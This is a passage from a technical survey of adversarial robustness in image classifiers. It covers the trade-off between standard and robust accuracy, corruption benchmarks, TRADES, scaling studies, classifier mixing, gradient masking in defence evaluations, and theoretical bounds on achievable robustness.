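
Adversarial training and training on noise both improve overall average accuracy by almost five points, but they greatly reduce accuracy on fog and low contrast. At the most severe contrast level, accuracy was 85.7% after ordinary training, 55.3% after adversarial training and 19.4% after training on noise.

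Ford and colleagues left the reason open, but a plausible one is that both methods train a network to ignore faint differences between pixels. That helps against noise, which adds faint differences, and against some blurs, which remove fine detail that the network no longer relies on. But fog and low contrast shrink every difference in the image, including the ones that show the object. If two regions differ by 40/255, cutting the contrast to a fifth leaves a difference of 8/255, no larger than the changes that adversarial training trained the network to ignore. Consistent with this explanation, training on stronger noise ($\sigma = 0.4$) made the contrast problem appear at a lower severity, with 36.5% accuracy at the middle severity compared with 63.7% for the weaker noise.

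It would also explain why smaller perturbation budgets in training work better against corruptions. *Towards Alternative Techniques for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2022) found that networks adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255 had the highest average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, ahead of those trained with 8/255. On ImageNet, *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) tested 20 adversarially trained networks and found that accuracy on ImageNet-C closely followed standard accuracy, which adversarial training lowers. On ObjectNet, which shows objects from unusual angles and against unusual backgrounds, accuracy fell further than the loss of standard accuracy would predict.

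Corruption scores have weaknesses too. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on noisy images labelled 57% of ImageNet images correctly under the heaviest Gaussian noise, but only 10% when they used ImageNet-C's published files, which differ only by JPEG compression that is hard to see. ImageNet-C also applies one corruption at a time, so it misses any interaction between corruptions, as *TESTNAV* (2026) points out. Many of its corruptions are no longer new to current models. According to *LAION-C*, training images collected from the web already contain blur and compression artefacts, and recent models' scores on the older benchmarks are close to the ceiling.

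### Correlation across networks is not a guarantee for one

Researchers disagree about whether robustness to corruptions is related to robustness to attacks. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) found that training on common perturbations did not protect against attacks, nor did training on attacks protect against common perturbations, and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent. *Robust NAS under adversarial training* (2024) compared 6,466 network designs, all adversarially trained, and found that accuracy under attack correlated fairly strongly with accuracy on every type of corruption except contrast. The paper's conclusion that searching for robust designs can give a "robust guarantee" under such shifts is too strong, because all the networks had the same kind of training. In that setting a better design can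 raise both scores at once, and the correlation may vanish for networks trained differently.

A classifier can be robust to common corruptions but have almost no robustness to adversarial attacks. Two networks on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard label 92.8% and 89.6% of CIFAR-10-C images correctly, compared with 82.8% for the best network there trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks. Li and colleagues attacked the first two networks within the usual $\ell_\infty$ budget and measured robust accuracies of 1.00% and 0.16%, even though the second had been trained partly with a form of adversarial training.

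Exceptions also occur among adversarially trained networks. Li and colleagues found that robust accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images predicts robust accuracy on corrupted ones almost perfectly across networks ($R^2 = 0.98$, where 1 is a perfect straight-line fit). Gaussian noise lowered robust accuracy by 9 points on average, but by 46 points for one published network. The fit was looser for unseen attacks not based on a norm ($R^2 = 0.62$), and each extra 10 points of robust accuracy on the training perturbation came with only 3.7 extra points on these attacks.

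Training on noise gives some robustness to very small attacks. In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020), it raised an ImageNet network's accuracy under an $\ell_\infty$ attack from 18.1% to 28.1% without reducing standard accuracy. The attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.001 of the pixel range, about a sixteenth of the usual 4/255. An adversarially trained network reached 58.5% under the same attack, but its standard accuracy was 60.5%, compared with about 75% for the other two networks.

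The link between adversarial robustness and robustness to noise is more useful for detecting failed defences than for confirming that a defence works. The half-space formula implies that if a network's boundary is nearly flat, moving it away from an image must also reduce errors in noise. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that had only masked their gradients, and none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. Measuring accuracy in noise requires no attack, but it can lead to rejecting a sound defence, such as the adversarially trained MNIST network, which does poorly in noise.

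## How much accuracy do robust classifiers give up, and what has reduced the loss?

Robust image classifiers are on average 4 to 14 percentage points less accurate on unmodified test images than ordinary networks of the same design, depending on the dataset and the perturbation budget. These averages come from Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares 186 robust models from the RobustBench leaderboard with undefended models. Papers on robustness usually report a network's standard accuracy and its accuracy under attack, but seldom the standard accuracy the same network would have had after ordinary training, so readers can't tell how much accuracy was lost.

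| Test | Robust models | Mean standard accuracy | Mean accuracy under AutoAttack | Mean loss, same or similar design | Mean loss, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_2$ budget 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
| ImageNet, $\ell_\infty$ budget 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
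| CIFAR-100, $\ell_\infty$ budget 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

A loss of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 more than doubles the error rate, from about 5% to about 12.5%. The loss on CIFAR-100 is nearly twice as large, even though the number of images, their size and the perturbation budget are the same. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so a classifier must make finer distinctions and has only 500 training images per class instead of 5,000. The averages don't show which of these matters more. ImageNet has even more classes, but its loss isn't directly comparable because the usual budget is half as large.

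### What counts as a fair baseline

The size of the loss depends heavily on which ordinary classifier is used for comparison. In Bunzel's data, the average $\ell_\infty$-robust model on CIFAR-10 is 7.6 points less accurate than an ordinary model of the same design and 12.0 points less accurate than the best ordinary classifier, which scores 99.5%. On ImageNet, where the best ordinary classifier scores 91.0%, the average loss grows from 8.5 points to 17.9. The larger figures might matter to a buyer choosing between products, but they include accuracy lost by using an older or smaller network, so the same-design comparison is better for judging what adversarial training does.

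That comparison has problems too, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published papers and model collections instead of retraining the networks. Only 90 of the robust models have an exact match, and another 94 have an approximate one. For example, WideResNet-70-16 (the numbers give depth and width) is a common choice for robust training, but Bunzel found no published ordinary accuracy for it on CIFAR-10 and used the 95.34% of the smaller WideResNet-40-8. That figure is probably too low, since WideResNet-28-10, also smaller than WideResNet-70-16, reaches 96.0%.

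One of the CIFAR-100 matches appears to use a CIFAR-10 baseline by mistake. The most robust CIFAR-100 model has a standard accuracy of 75.13%, and Bunzel puts it 20.21 points below its baseline. That implies a baseline of 95.34%, which is the accuracy of WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores 80.75% on CIFAR-100, so the real loss is probably closer to 6 points than to 20. If other approximate matches have the same error, the CIFAR-100 average of 17.5 points is too high. The average of 14.0 points from exact matches is safer, although it comes from only ten models.

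Differences in training data also complicate the comparison. About a quarter of the robust CIFAR models used extra data, while many of the ordinary baselines come from the original papers on each design. A robust network trained on millions of extra images may look closer to its baseline than it would if both had been trained on the same images.

Three robust models score higher than their baselines, though Bunzel counts only two, and none is a convincing case of robustness without any loss of accuracy. Two are $\ell_2$-robust CIFAR-10 models, which lead baselines that are only approximate matches by 0.40 and 0.17 points. Both would fall short of WideResNet-28-10, which scores 96.0%. The third is an ImageNet model that leads an exact match by 0.39 points. This lead may also disappear, because for many ImageNet designs Bunzel used the accuracy from the original training recipe even where an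 improved recipe exists.

A controlled comparison on ImageNet found a similar loss. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) compared robust and ordinary versions of three transformers from the XCiT family. The ordinary versions had accuracies between 80.4% and 82.7%, and adversarial training lowered accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

### When adversarial training raises standard accuracy

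Adversarial training doesn't always lower standard accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on different-sized subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a reduced version of ImageNet. With few training images, adversarial training gave higher standard accuracy than ordinary training, mainly on MNIST. This advantage shrank and then reversed as the number of images grew. On the full datasets, training against larger perturbations gave lower standard accuracy, even when each training batch also included unmodified images.

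Their explanation is that adversarial training works as data augmentation, like training on shifted or mirrored copies of each image. The network learns from each perturbed copy that a certain change should not affect the label. This helps when there are too few images for the network to learn that without the copies, but it restricts the network when there are plenty.

The effect of adversarial training on standard accuracy also depends on the network's architecture. *RobustART* (2021) found that adversarial training on ImageNet with a budget of 0.5/255 raised the standard accuracy of transformers but lowered that of convolutional networks. Transformers have fewer built-in assumptions about images and usually need more data, so they may gain more from any augmentation. Training with this budget also requires much less robustness than training with the usual 4/255.

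### Choosing a point on the trade-off

TRADES, the variant of adversarial training mentioned earlier, lets a designer choose how much accuracy to give up. It divides robust error into two parts. The first is ordinary error, the share of images the classifier mislabels even when they are unaltered. The second is the share it labels correctly but that a change within the budget can move across the decision boundary. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call this second part the boundary error. In the earlier made-up test set of 100 images, the robust error of 40% consists of 5% ordinary error and 35% boundary error.

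TRADES gives each part its own term in the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(x, y; \theta) + \beta \max_{\delta \in \Delta} D\big(p(x),\, p(x+\delta)\big)\Big].$$

Here $p(x)$ is the list of probabilities that the network assigns to the possible labels for image $x$, and $D$ measures how far two such lists differ. The first term rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second penalises any change in those probabilities caused by a perturbation within the budget, whether or not the original answer was correct. Ordinary adversarial training has only one term, so it has no such weight to adjust.

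The weight $\beta$ sets the balance between accuracy and robustness. Zhang, Xing and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ten settings of $\beta$ and tested each network with 20-step PGD at a budget of about 8/255. Five of the settings are below.

| Weight $\beta$ | Standard accuracy | Measured robust accuracy (PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
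| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As the weight increases, each point of robustness gained comes with a much larger loss of standard accuracy. Between weights of 0.1 and 1, robust accuracy rises by about 4 points for each point of standard accuracy lost. Between 3 and 5, it rises by less than half a point. Standard and robust accuracy can both be high on an easy task. On MNIST, with perturbations of up to a tenth of the pixel range, the same range of weights raised measured robust accuracy from 91.1% to 95.7% and lowered standard accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

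TRADES also improved somewhat on earlier adversarial training. With a WideResNet-34-10 and $\beta = 1$, it gave 88.6% standard and 49.1% robust accuracy, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the network of Mądry and colleagues. With $\beta = 6$, the figures were 84.9% and 56.6%. The same architecture reached 95.3% standard accuracy after ordinary training, so even the $\beta = 1$ network lost almost 7 points. All of these robust accuracies were measured with PGD, and AutoAttack might well give lower ones.

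### More data and larger networks

On RobustBench, the most robust models also have higher than average standard accuracy. The ten most robust $\ell_\infty$ models for CIFAR-10 have a mean standard accuracy of 93.7%, compared with 87.5% for all 98. On ImageNet, the ten most robust average 77.9%, compared with 73.1% for all 30. Bunzel's other two tests show the same pattern. If every method were confined to a single curve like the one in the table, the most robust models would have the lowest standard accuracy. Designers trade accuracy against robustness when they adjust a single method, but more data, larger networks and better training have improved both.

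Extra data made a large difference, because adversarial training tends to overfit a set of only 50,000 images. One source is real images without labels. The second term of TRADES doesn't use labels, so it can be computed on these images directly. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combined it with labels predicted by an ordinary classifier, a method called robust self-training. Another source is a generative model trained on the dataset, which can produce millions of new images.

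The RobustBench entries copied in Carlini's *Initial Query* give an idea of the gains on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Extra training images | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 100 million synthetic | 87.4% | 58.5% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 10 million synthetic | 86.7% | 60.3% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Real, unlabelled | 89.7% | 59.5% |

The PreActResNet-18 is close in size and design to the ResNet-18 in the TRADES table, which at $\beta = 5$ scored 81.7% on unmodified images and 50.6% under attack. The PreActResNet-18 is almost 6 points better on unmodified images and 8 points better under attack, even though its test was harder. An ordinary ResNet-18 scores 93.0% in VanillaBench, so the loss of standard accuracy fell from about 11 points to about 6. The synthetic images may not account for all of this improvement, since other parts of the training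 recipe improved in the same years.

These gains are consistent with the results of Tsipras and colleagues, who compared robust and ordinary networks trained on the same images and found that more data helped both, but helped the ordinary ones more. Studies of synthetic data usually compare a robust network with earlier robust networks. They show that the standard accuracy of robust classifiers has risen, but not that these classifiers now give up less accuracy relative to ordinary ones. Testing that would require training the largest designs in the ordinary way on the same millions of synthetic images.

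### How far scale can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with the size of the network and the training set. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. The images came from seven versions of image generators and varied widely in realism. Each network saw each image only once.

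They then fitted formulas to the loss on attacked test images. For perfectly realistic training images, the simplest one is

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. Less realistic images raise both $B$ and $E$, so producing more images of poor quality eventually stops helping.

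The formulas suggested that earlier record-holding networks were too large for the amount of data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this by training a network with 79 million parameters, using as much computation as the previous record-holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network reached 71.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, almost a percentage point more than the larger one, and 93.1% standard accuracy. A network trained only on synthetic images reached 71.7% under AutoAttack and 93.3% standard accuracy. The largest network, WideResNet-94-16, was trained on 500 million samples and set a record of 73.71% under AutoAttack, with 93.68% standard accuracy.

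Standard and robust accuracy therefore rose together as computation increased. WideResNet-94-16's standard accuracy is still 2.3 points below the 96.0% that a much smaller, ordinary WideResNet-28-10 achieves with the original training images. An ordinary network of the same size as WideResNet-94-16 would probably widen the gap.

Even with perfectly realistic synthetic images and unlimited computation, the formulas predict that robust accuracy levels off near 90%. Getting close to that level would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, which the researchers equate to roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. The record network needed a little over $10^{21}$, so gaining the remaining 16 points would take nearly a billion times as much computation.

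This extrapolation deserves caution because it spans nine orders of magnitude and rests on a single dataset and a single family of networks. However, the formulas correctly predicted which network sizes would use computation efficiently, and two different versions gave similar values for $E$ (0.48 and 0.52). The predicted ceiling applies only to this way of training, so a better method could raise it or reach it sooner. The test itself may account for part of the ceiling, because people also mislabelled many of the attacked images in a small study by the same team.

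The predicted plateau is in robust accuracy. The formulas don't predict standard accuracy separately, so they can't show whether enough scale would eliminate the loss on unmodified images.

### Mixing a robust and an ordinary classifier

Another way to recover accuracy is to combine a robust classifier with an ordinary one. *MixedNUTS* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) takes a weighted average of their label probabilities, with a weight $\alpha$ of at least one half on the robust classifier. Neither network needs further training.

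The method exploits a difference in confidence. Robust classifiers tend to be much more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even on attacked images. Ordinary classifiers are often extremely confident in the wrong answers that an attack induces. MixedNUTS therefore ignores the ordinary classifier's confidence and counts its answer as a full vote for one label, worth $1 - \alpha$ in the average. This vote cannot overturn the robust classifier's answer if

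$$\text{margin} > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha},$$

where the margin is the gap between the robust classifier's two highest probabilities. With $\alpha = 0.6$, the threshold is about 0.67. If the robust classifier is right and stays above this margin throughout the allowed region, the mixture is safe on that image however badly the ordinary classifier fails. If it is wrong but hesitant on an unmodified image, the ordinary classifier can correct it.

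The ideal robust classifier would have a large margin on every attacked image that it gets right and a small one on every unmodified image that it gets wrong. Bai and colleagues bring an existing classifier closer to this ideal with a formula that enlarges large margins and shrinks small ones. They first measure the margins on a small set of images using an attack, then choose the formula's three adjustable numbers together with $\alpha$ by a search that takes seconds on a laptop. The table compares the robust classifier alone with the mixture, under an $\ell_\infty$ attack.

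| Dataset | Robust classifier alone: standard / robust | MixedNUTS: standard / robust |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.3% / 71.1% | 95.2% / 69.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.2% / 42.7% | 83.1% / 41.8% |
| ImageNet | 78.9% / 59.6% | 81.5% / 58.5% |

Mixing had its most impressive result on CIFAR-100, where it raised standard accuracy by 7.9 points and lowered robustness by 0.9 points. Part of the gain comes from the ordinary classifier, which had extra training data. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, mixtures of an ordinary network and a TRADES network also gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than single networks trained at intermediate TRADES weights. A TRADES network as large as the whole mixture did no better than the smaller TRADES network.

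Among the $\ell_\infty$-robust CIFAR-10 models in VanillaBench, an earlier mixed classifier from members of the same team also comes closest to its baseline, with 95.23% accuracy against 95.34%. (VanillaBench lists this score under MixedNUTS.) The baseline is again the approximate one from WideResNet-40-8. The mixture contains an ordinary classifier that is more accurate than that baseline, so it loses more than 0.11 points relative to that classifier.

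Mixed systems need especially careful tests, because combining networks can easily mask gradients. A defence called "Ensemble Everything Everywhere", which combines a network's internal signals at several noisy image resolutions, had a reported accuracy of 62% under attack on CIFAR-10. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found severe gradient masking and used standard adaptive techniques to reduce this accuracy to 11%, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. Attack evaluations can also contain mistakes, and an earlier version of their report had a bug that allowed perturbations ten times too large.

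MixedNUTS could appear more robust than it is, because turning the ordinary classifier's answer into a full vote removes the gradient that many attacks follow. Bai and colleagues therefore tested it with a version of AutoAttack that they had strengthened and adapted to the mixture. On CIFAR-10, they had chosen settings to preserve 98.5% of the robust classifier's accuracy under attack, which would give 70.0%, and their attack reduced accuracy to 69.7%. This result is plausible, because if masked gradients had defeated the attack, accuracy would probably have stayed well above 70.0%. An attack by outside researchers would still be stronger evidence, since Bai and colleagues were testing their own method.

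### Records since 2024

The CIFAR-10 record has moved little since the scaling study. In *MeanSparse*, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024) modified the record network after training so that any internal value close to its usual average is replaced with that average. Small perturbations often work through these small variations, which carry little information about the label. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%, while standard accuracy stayed at about 93.6%. The same change raised the best results on CIFAR-100 from 42.67% to 44.78% and on ImageNet from 59.56% to 62.12%, again with almost no loss of standard accuracy.

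These gains required no additional training, so they don't conflict with scaling laws that assume a fixed method. They may be overstated, though, because the replacement step has a gradient of zero near the average, and steps without a useful gradient have caused attacks to miss adversarial examples before. An improvement of one or two points could disappear under an attack designed for this step.

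In June 2026, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the network of Bartoldson and colleagues as first on RobustBench for CIFAR-10. Bunzel, who ranks the MeanSparse version first, found no model on the leaderboard from after 2024. This may be partly because researchers have moved on to other problems, but the scaling laws would also predict a standstill, since each further point of robust accuracy requires much more computation.

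Much of the newer work improves the trade-off in smaller networks. *Robust Alignment* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines training images so close to the decision boundary that a tenth of the usual perturbation budget is enough to change their label. Using weaker perturbations on these images during training hardly affected robustness and could raise standard accuracy, while using weaker perturbations on the other images badly damaged robustness. Their method builds on this finding, and they report that it balances accuracy and robustness better than 14 earlier methods on networks up to the size of WideResNet-28-10.

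Other recent methods start well below the records. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, adapt a pretrained transformer by changing only about 5% of its parameters. The fully trained network they compare it with has 85.0% standard accuracy and 43.6% accuracy under PGD attack on CIFAR-10. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) raised the robustness of a ResNet-18 by 5 points under the paper's strictest combination of attacks, with a "modest decrease in clean accuracy". These results are useful for training with less compute, but they don't test the predicted ceiling.

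The clearest evidence that scale can still improve both accuracy and robustness comes from ImageNet. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) trained very large transformers on DataComp-1B, a collection of web images, and then on ImageNet. To reduce the computation needed, they ran most of the training on images only 84 pixels wide and used attacks of two or three steps. Their largest network beat the previous $\ell_\infty$ record by 11.4 points. They report 83.9% standard accuracy and 71.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 78.8% and 62.1% for the best ImageNet model in VanillaBench.

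This jump is much larger than any on CIFAR-10 in recent years, so the CIFAR-10 forecast may not apply to datasets with far more real images. The network is still 7.1 points less accurate than the best ordinary ImageNet classifier in VanillaBench. Without a comparison to an ordinary network of the same design trained on the same images, it is unclear how much of that difference is due to adversarial training.

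## Can any classifier be both accurate and robust?

The reported accuracy losses come from classifiers that people have managed to train, so they don't show whether a better method would avoid the losses. That depends on whether a classifier with both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy exists for the data. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues described data for which no such classifier exists, no matter how many training examples are available. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues replied that real images are different and that the trade-off is "not inherent".

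### Data for which no classifier has both

Tramèr and Boneh reused this data in their proof that robustness to one kind of perturbation can conflict with robustness to another. Each input has one robust feature, which here matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features that are each almost pure noise.

Suppose there are 10,000 faint features, each with standard deviation 1 and a mean of 0.03 for label +1 or −0.03 for label −1. Each feature has the right sign only 51.2% of the time. Their average has the same mean but a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and it has the right sign 99.87% of the time.

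An attacker with an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.06 can lower every faint feature of a +1 input by 0.06. This shifts their mean from 0.03 to −0.03, the mean for the other class, so their average has the right sign only 0.13% of the time. The sturdy feature is always +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't reverse its sign.

| Classifier | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the faint features | 99.87% | 0.13% |
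| Sturdy feature alone | 95% | 95% |
| Best combination for unmodified inputs | 99.95% | about 0.6% |

The theorem of Tsipras and colleagues extends this to every possible classifier. If the sturdy feature is right with probability $p$ and the classifier's standard error rate is $e$, then

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\, e$$

for any budget of at least twice the faint features' mean. With $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is 95%, which the sturdy feature alone achieves.

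Like Tramèr and Boneh's argument, the proof compares two groups of inputs that look identical, but here one group is unmodified. In both groups, the sturdy feature is +1 and the faint features lean towards −1. The unmodified group consists of inputs with label −1 whose sturdy feature is wrong, which is 5% of that class. The other group consists of attacked inputs with label +1 whose sturdy feature is right, which is 95% of that class. No classifier can distinguish the groups, so it outputs +1 equally often in both, which is correct for the attacked inputs and wrong for the unmodified ones. Since the attacked group is 19 times as large, each percentage point of standard error allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy. When an attacked input's sturdy feature is also wrong, the input looks like a typical member of the other class, and classifying such inputs correctly causes far more errors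 on unmodified inputs than it prevents on attacked ones.

More data doesn't remove the limit, because the limit applies even to someone who knows the distribution exactly. Accuracy and robustness conflict only when the attacker can change the faint features enough to make them look as if they came from the other class. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01, a classifier that averages the faint features has 99.87% standard accuracy and 97.7% robust accuracy.

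Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers of MNIST digits. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels weakly related to the label, while adversarial training ignored pixels below a certain strength. Ordinary training on the strongly related pixels alone also gave a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised standard accuracy and lowered robustness. But linear classifiers are a narrow class, and Yang and colleagues also trained a neural network on MNIST. It scored 99.51% on unmodified digits after ordinary training and 99.59% after training with TRADES. The TRADES version scored 98.73% under PGD with a budget of 0.1.

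### If the classes are far enough apart

No classifier can be both accurate and robust on two images from different classes if an attacker can turn both into the same picture. An attacker who can move each image by at most $\epsilon$ can do this only if the images are within $2\epsilon$ of each other. Yang and colleagues measured the $\ell_\infty$ distance from each image to the nearest one with a different label in MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet (nine classes, with images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels).

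| Dataset | Twice the budget | Smallest gap within the training set | Smallest gap between test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

On CIFAR-10, any two training images of different classes differ by at least 54/255 in some pixel value. An attacker would have to move each image by 27/255 to make them identical, which is more than three times the usual perturbation budget.

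If such a gap holds for every image that could ever occur, a classifier with perfect standard and robust accuracy exists. Let $S_k$ be the set of all possible images with label $k$, and suppose that any two of these sets are at least $2r$ apart, with $r$ greater than $\epsilon$. The classifier picks the label whose set is nearest to the input. Take an image $x$ with label $y$ and an attacked version $x'$ at most $\epsilon$ away. Since $x$ belongs to $S_y$, the distance from $x'$ to $S_y$ is at most $\epsilon$. For any other label $j$, the triangle inequality gives

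$$\mathrm{dist}(x', S_j) \ge \mathrm{dist}(x, S_j) - \epsilon \ge 2r - \epsilon > \epsilon \ge \mathrm{dist}(x', S_y).$$

So $S_y$ is still the nearest set, and the classification is correct. The classifier's scores are distances, which can't change by more than the distance the input moves. LipNeXt's layers have the same bounded sensitivity by design.

Even if a share $q$ of images lies within $2\epsilon$ of some possible image of another class, the nearest-set classifier still gets all the others right under every allowed perturbation, so its standard and robust accuracy are both at least $1 - q$. Robust CIFAR-10 models lose 7.6 points of standard accuracy on average. An unavoidable conflict could account for all of that loss only if at least 7.6% of CIFAR-10 images were within 16/255 of a possible image from a different class.

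The data of Tsipras and colleagues violates the condition completely. The faint features are normally distributed, and a normal distribution extends over all real values, so any combination of these features can occur with either label.

### What the measured gaps leave open

The proof concerns all images that could occur, but the measurements cover only images that someone collected. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reason that close pairs must be rare because none turned up in the test sets. That inference is weak because the images have thousands of dimensions.

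The example with 10,000 faint features shows that a wide separation between classes in a sample is weak evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. If we draw 50,000 inputs from it, the $\ell_\infty$ distance between every pair with different labels will almost certainly exceed 4, because each pair differs in 10,000 noisy numbers and some of those will be far apart by chance. That is more than 60 times the budget of 0.06, a far wider margin than in any of the four image datasets. Yet no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on this data.

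A control experiment by Yang and colleagues points to the same conclusion. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels and measured the gaps again. The smallest gap was 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between test and training images, both still above 0.062. The proof implies that a classifier could label all of those training images "correctly" and robustly, but no classifier can predict a new image's random label better than by guessing. True labels give a larger minimum gap, but the average distance to the nearest training image with a different label is almost the same, at 0.479 for true labels and 0.476 for random ones.

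Yang and colleagues also trained networks with access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, such a network reached 100.00% standard accuracy and 99.99% accuracy under attack. Networks of this kind can therefore represent a robust solution for 60,000 given images, but the result doesn't show that a solution exists for images the network has never seen.

Mislabelled images are a smaller problem. Before computing the gaps, the researchers dropped three of SVHN's 73,257 training images, including a duplicate that appeared once as a 1 and once as a 5. In Restricted ImageNet they dropped three pairs of duplicates, labelled once as a cat and once as a dog, and two other noisy images. So few exceptions barely affect the achievable accuracy. Some other datasets needed far more removals. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 more and found eight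 fully separated. In the other five, separating the classes required removing between 3% and 32% of the examples, mostly because the features were yes-or-no, which makes near-identical examples common.

Even when the classes are separated, the nearest-set classifier requires a complete list of possible images. In practice, one can instead copy the label of the nearest training image. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020), in *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, proved that on separated data this rule becomes both accurate and robust as the training set grows without limit. They also constructed another rule that becomes perfectly accurate on separated data but never robust. Learning to be robust can also take more data than learning to be accurate. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) proved that even when a straight boundary separates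 the classes with a margin, the robust error after a given number of examples can exceed the standard error by a factor proportional to the dimension.

Yang and colleagues showed that the collected images don't force a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but their measurements don't establish their broader conclusion that the trade-off is "not intrinsic" to image classification. A better reason to expect images of different classes to be separated is that two photographs within 16/255 of each other usually look like the same object to a person.

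### Counting the pairs an attacker can merge

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal, 2019) uses close pairs to derive an exact formula for the lowest possible robust error. Suppose a dataset has 100 cat images and 100 dog images, and a cat and a dog can be paired if an attacker can change both into the same picture. A classifier gives that picture only one label, so it is wrong about one of the two. If the attacker can form 20 such pairs without using any image twice, every classifier makes at least 20 errors on the 200 images, so its robust error is at least 10%.

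For two equally common classes, they proved that the best matching gives the exact minimum over all classifiers:

$$\text{lowest robust error} = \frac{1 - C}{2}.$$

$C$ is the smallest share of each class that must stay unmatched, which is 0.8 in the example. It is an optimal transport cost, the minimum total cost of moving one distribution onto another. Here, moving an image onto its partner costs 0 if the attacker can merge the two and 1 otherwise.

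On the data of Tsipras and colleagues, an attacker with a budget of just 0.03 can lower the faint features of one class and raise those of the other by that amount, so that they all have mean zero. Only the sturdy feature then carries information, so no classifier can exceed 95% robust accuracy. The formula limits only robust accuracy, while Tsipras and colleagues' theorem shows how much robust accuracy a classifier must give up to gain standard accuracy.

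*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (Dohmatob, 2020) extends the bound to more general attacks and emphasizes that it applies even to classifiers that make no errors on unperturbed inputs. For example, if two classes are equally common, and every input is 0 in one class and 1 in the other, a classifier can get them all right. But an attacker who can change each input by up to 0.5 can turn them all into 0.5, so robust accuracy can't exceed 50%.

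Bhagoji and colleagues also calculated the lower bound on robust error for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. As the perturbation budget grew, trained robust networks fell further behind the best possible result, most of all on CIFAR-10. Yang and colleagues report that the bound is zero at the usual budgets.

If no two collected images of different classes are within twice the budget, the calculation has no pairs to match and the bound must be zero, so the zero isn't independent support for the separation argument. The same calculation would also give zero on 50,000 inputs from the example with faint features, although the true minimum there is 5%. A positive bound would be more informative, since it would show that no classifier can be fully robust even on the collected images.

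### When a few errors put every input at risk

Another group of results starts from the errors a classifier already makes. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as "Adversarial Spheres", uses two clearly separated classes of points in 500 dimensions. One class lies on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. A classifier that separates them at a distance of 1.15 from the centre is always right, and it withstands any change shorter than 0.15.

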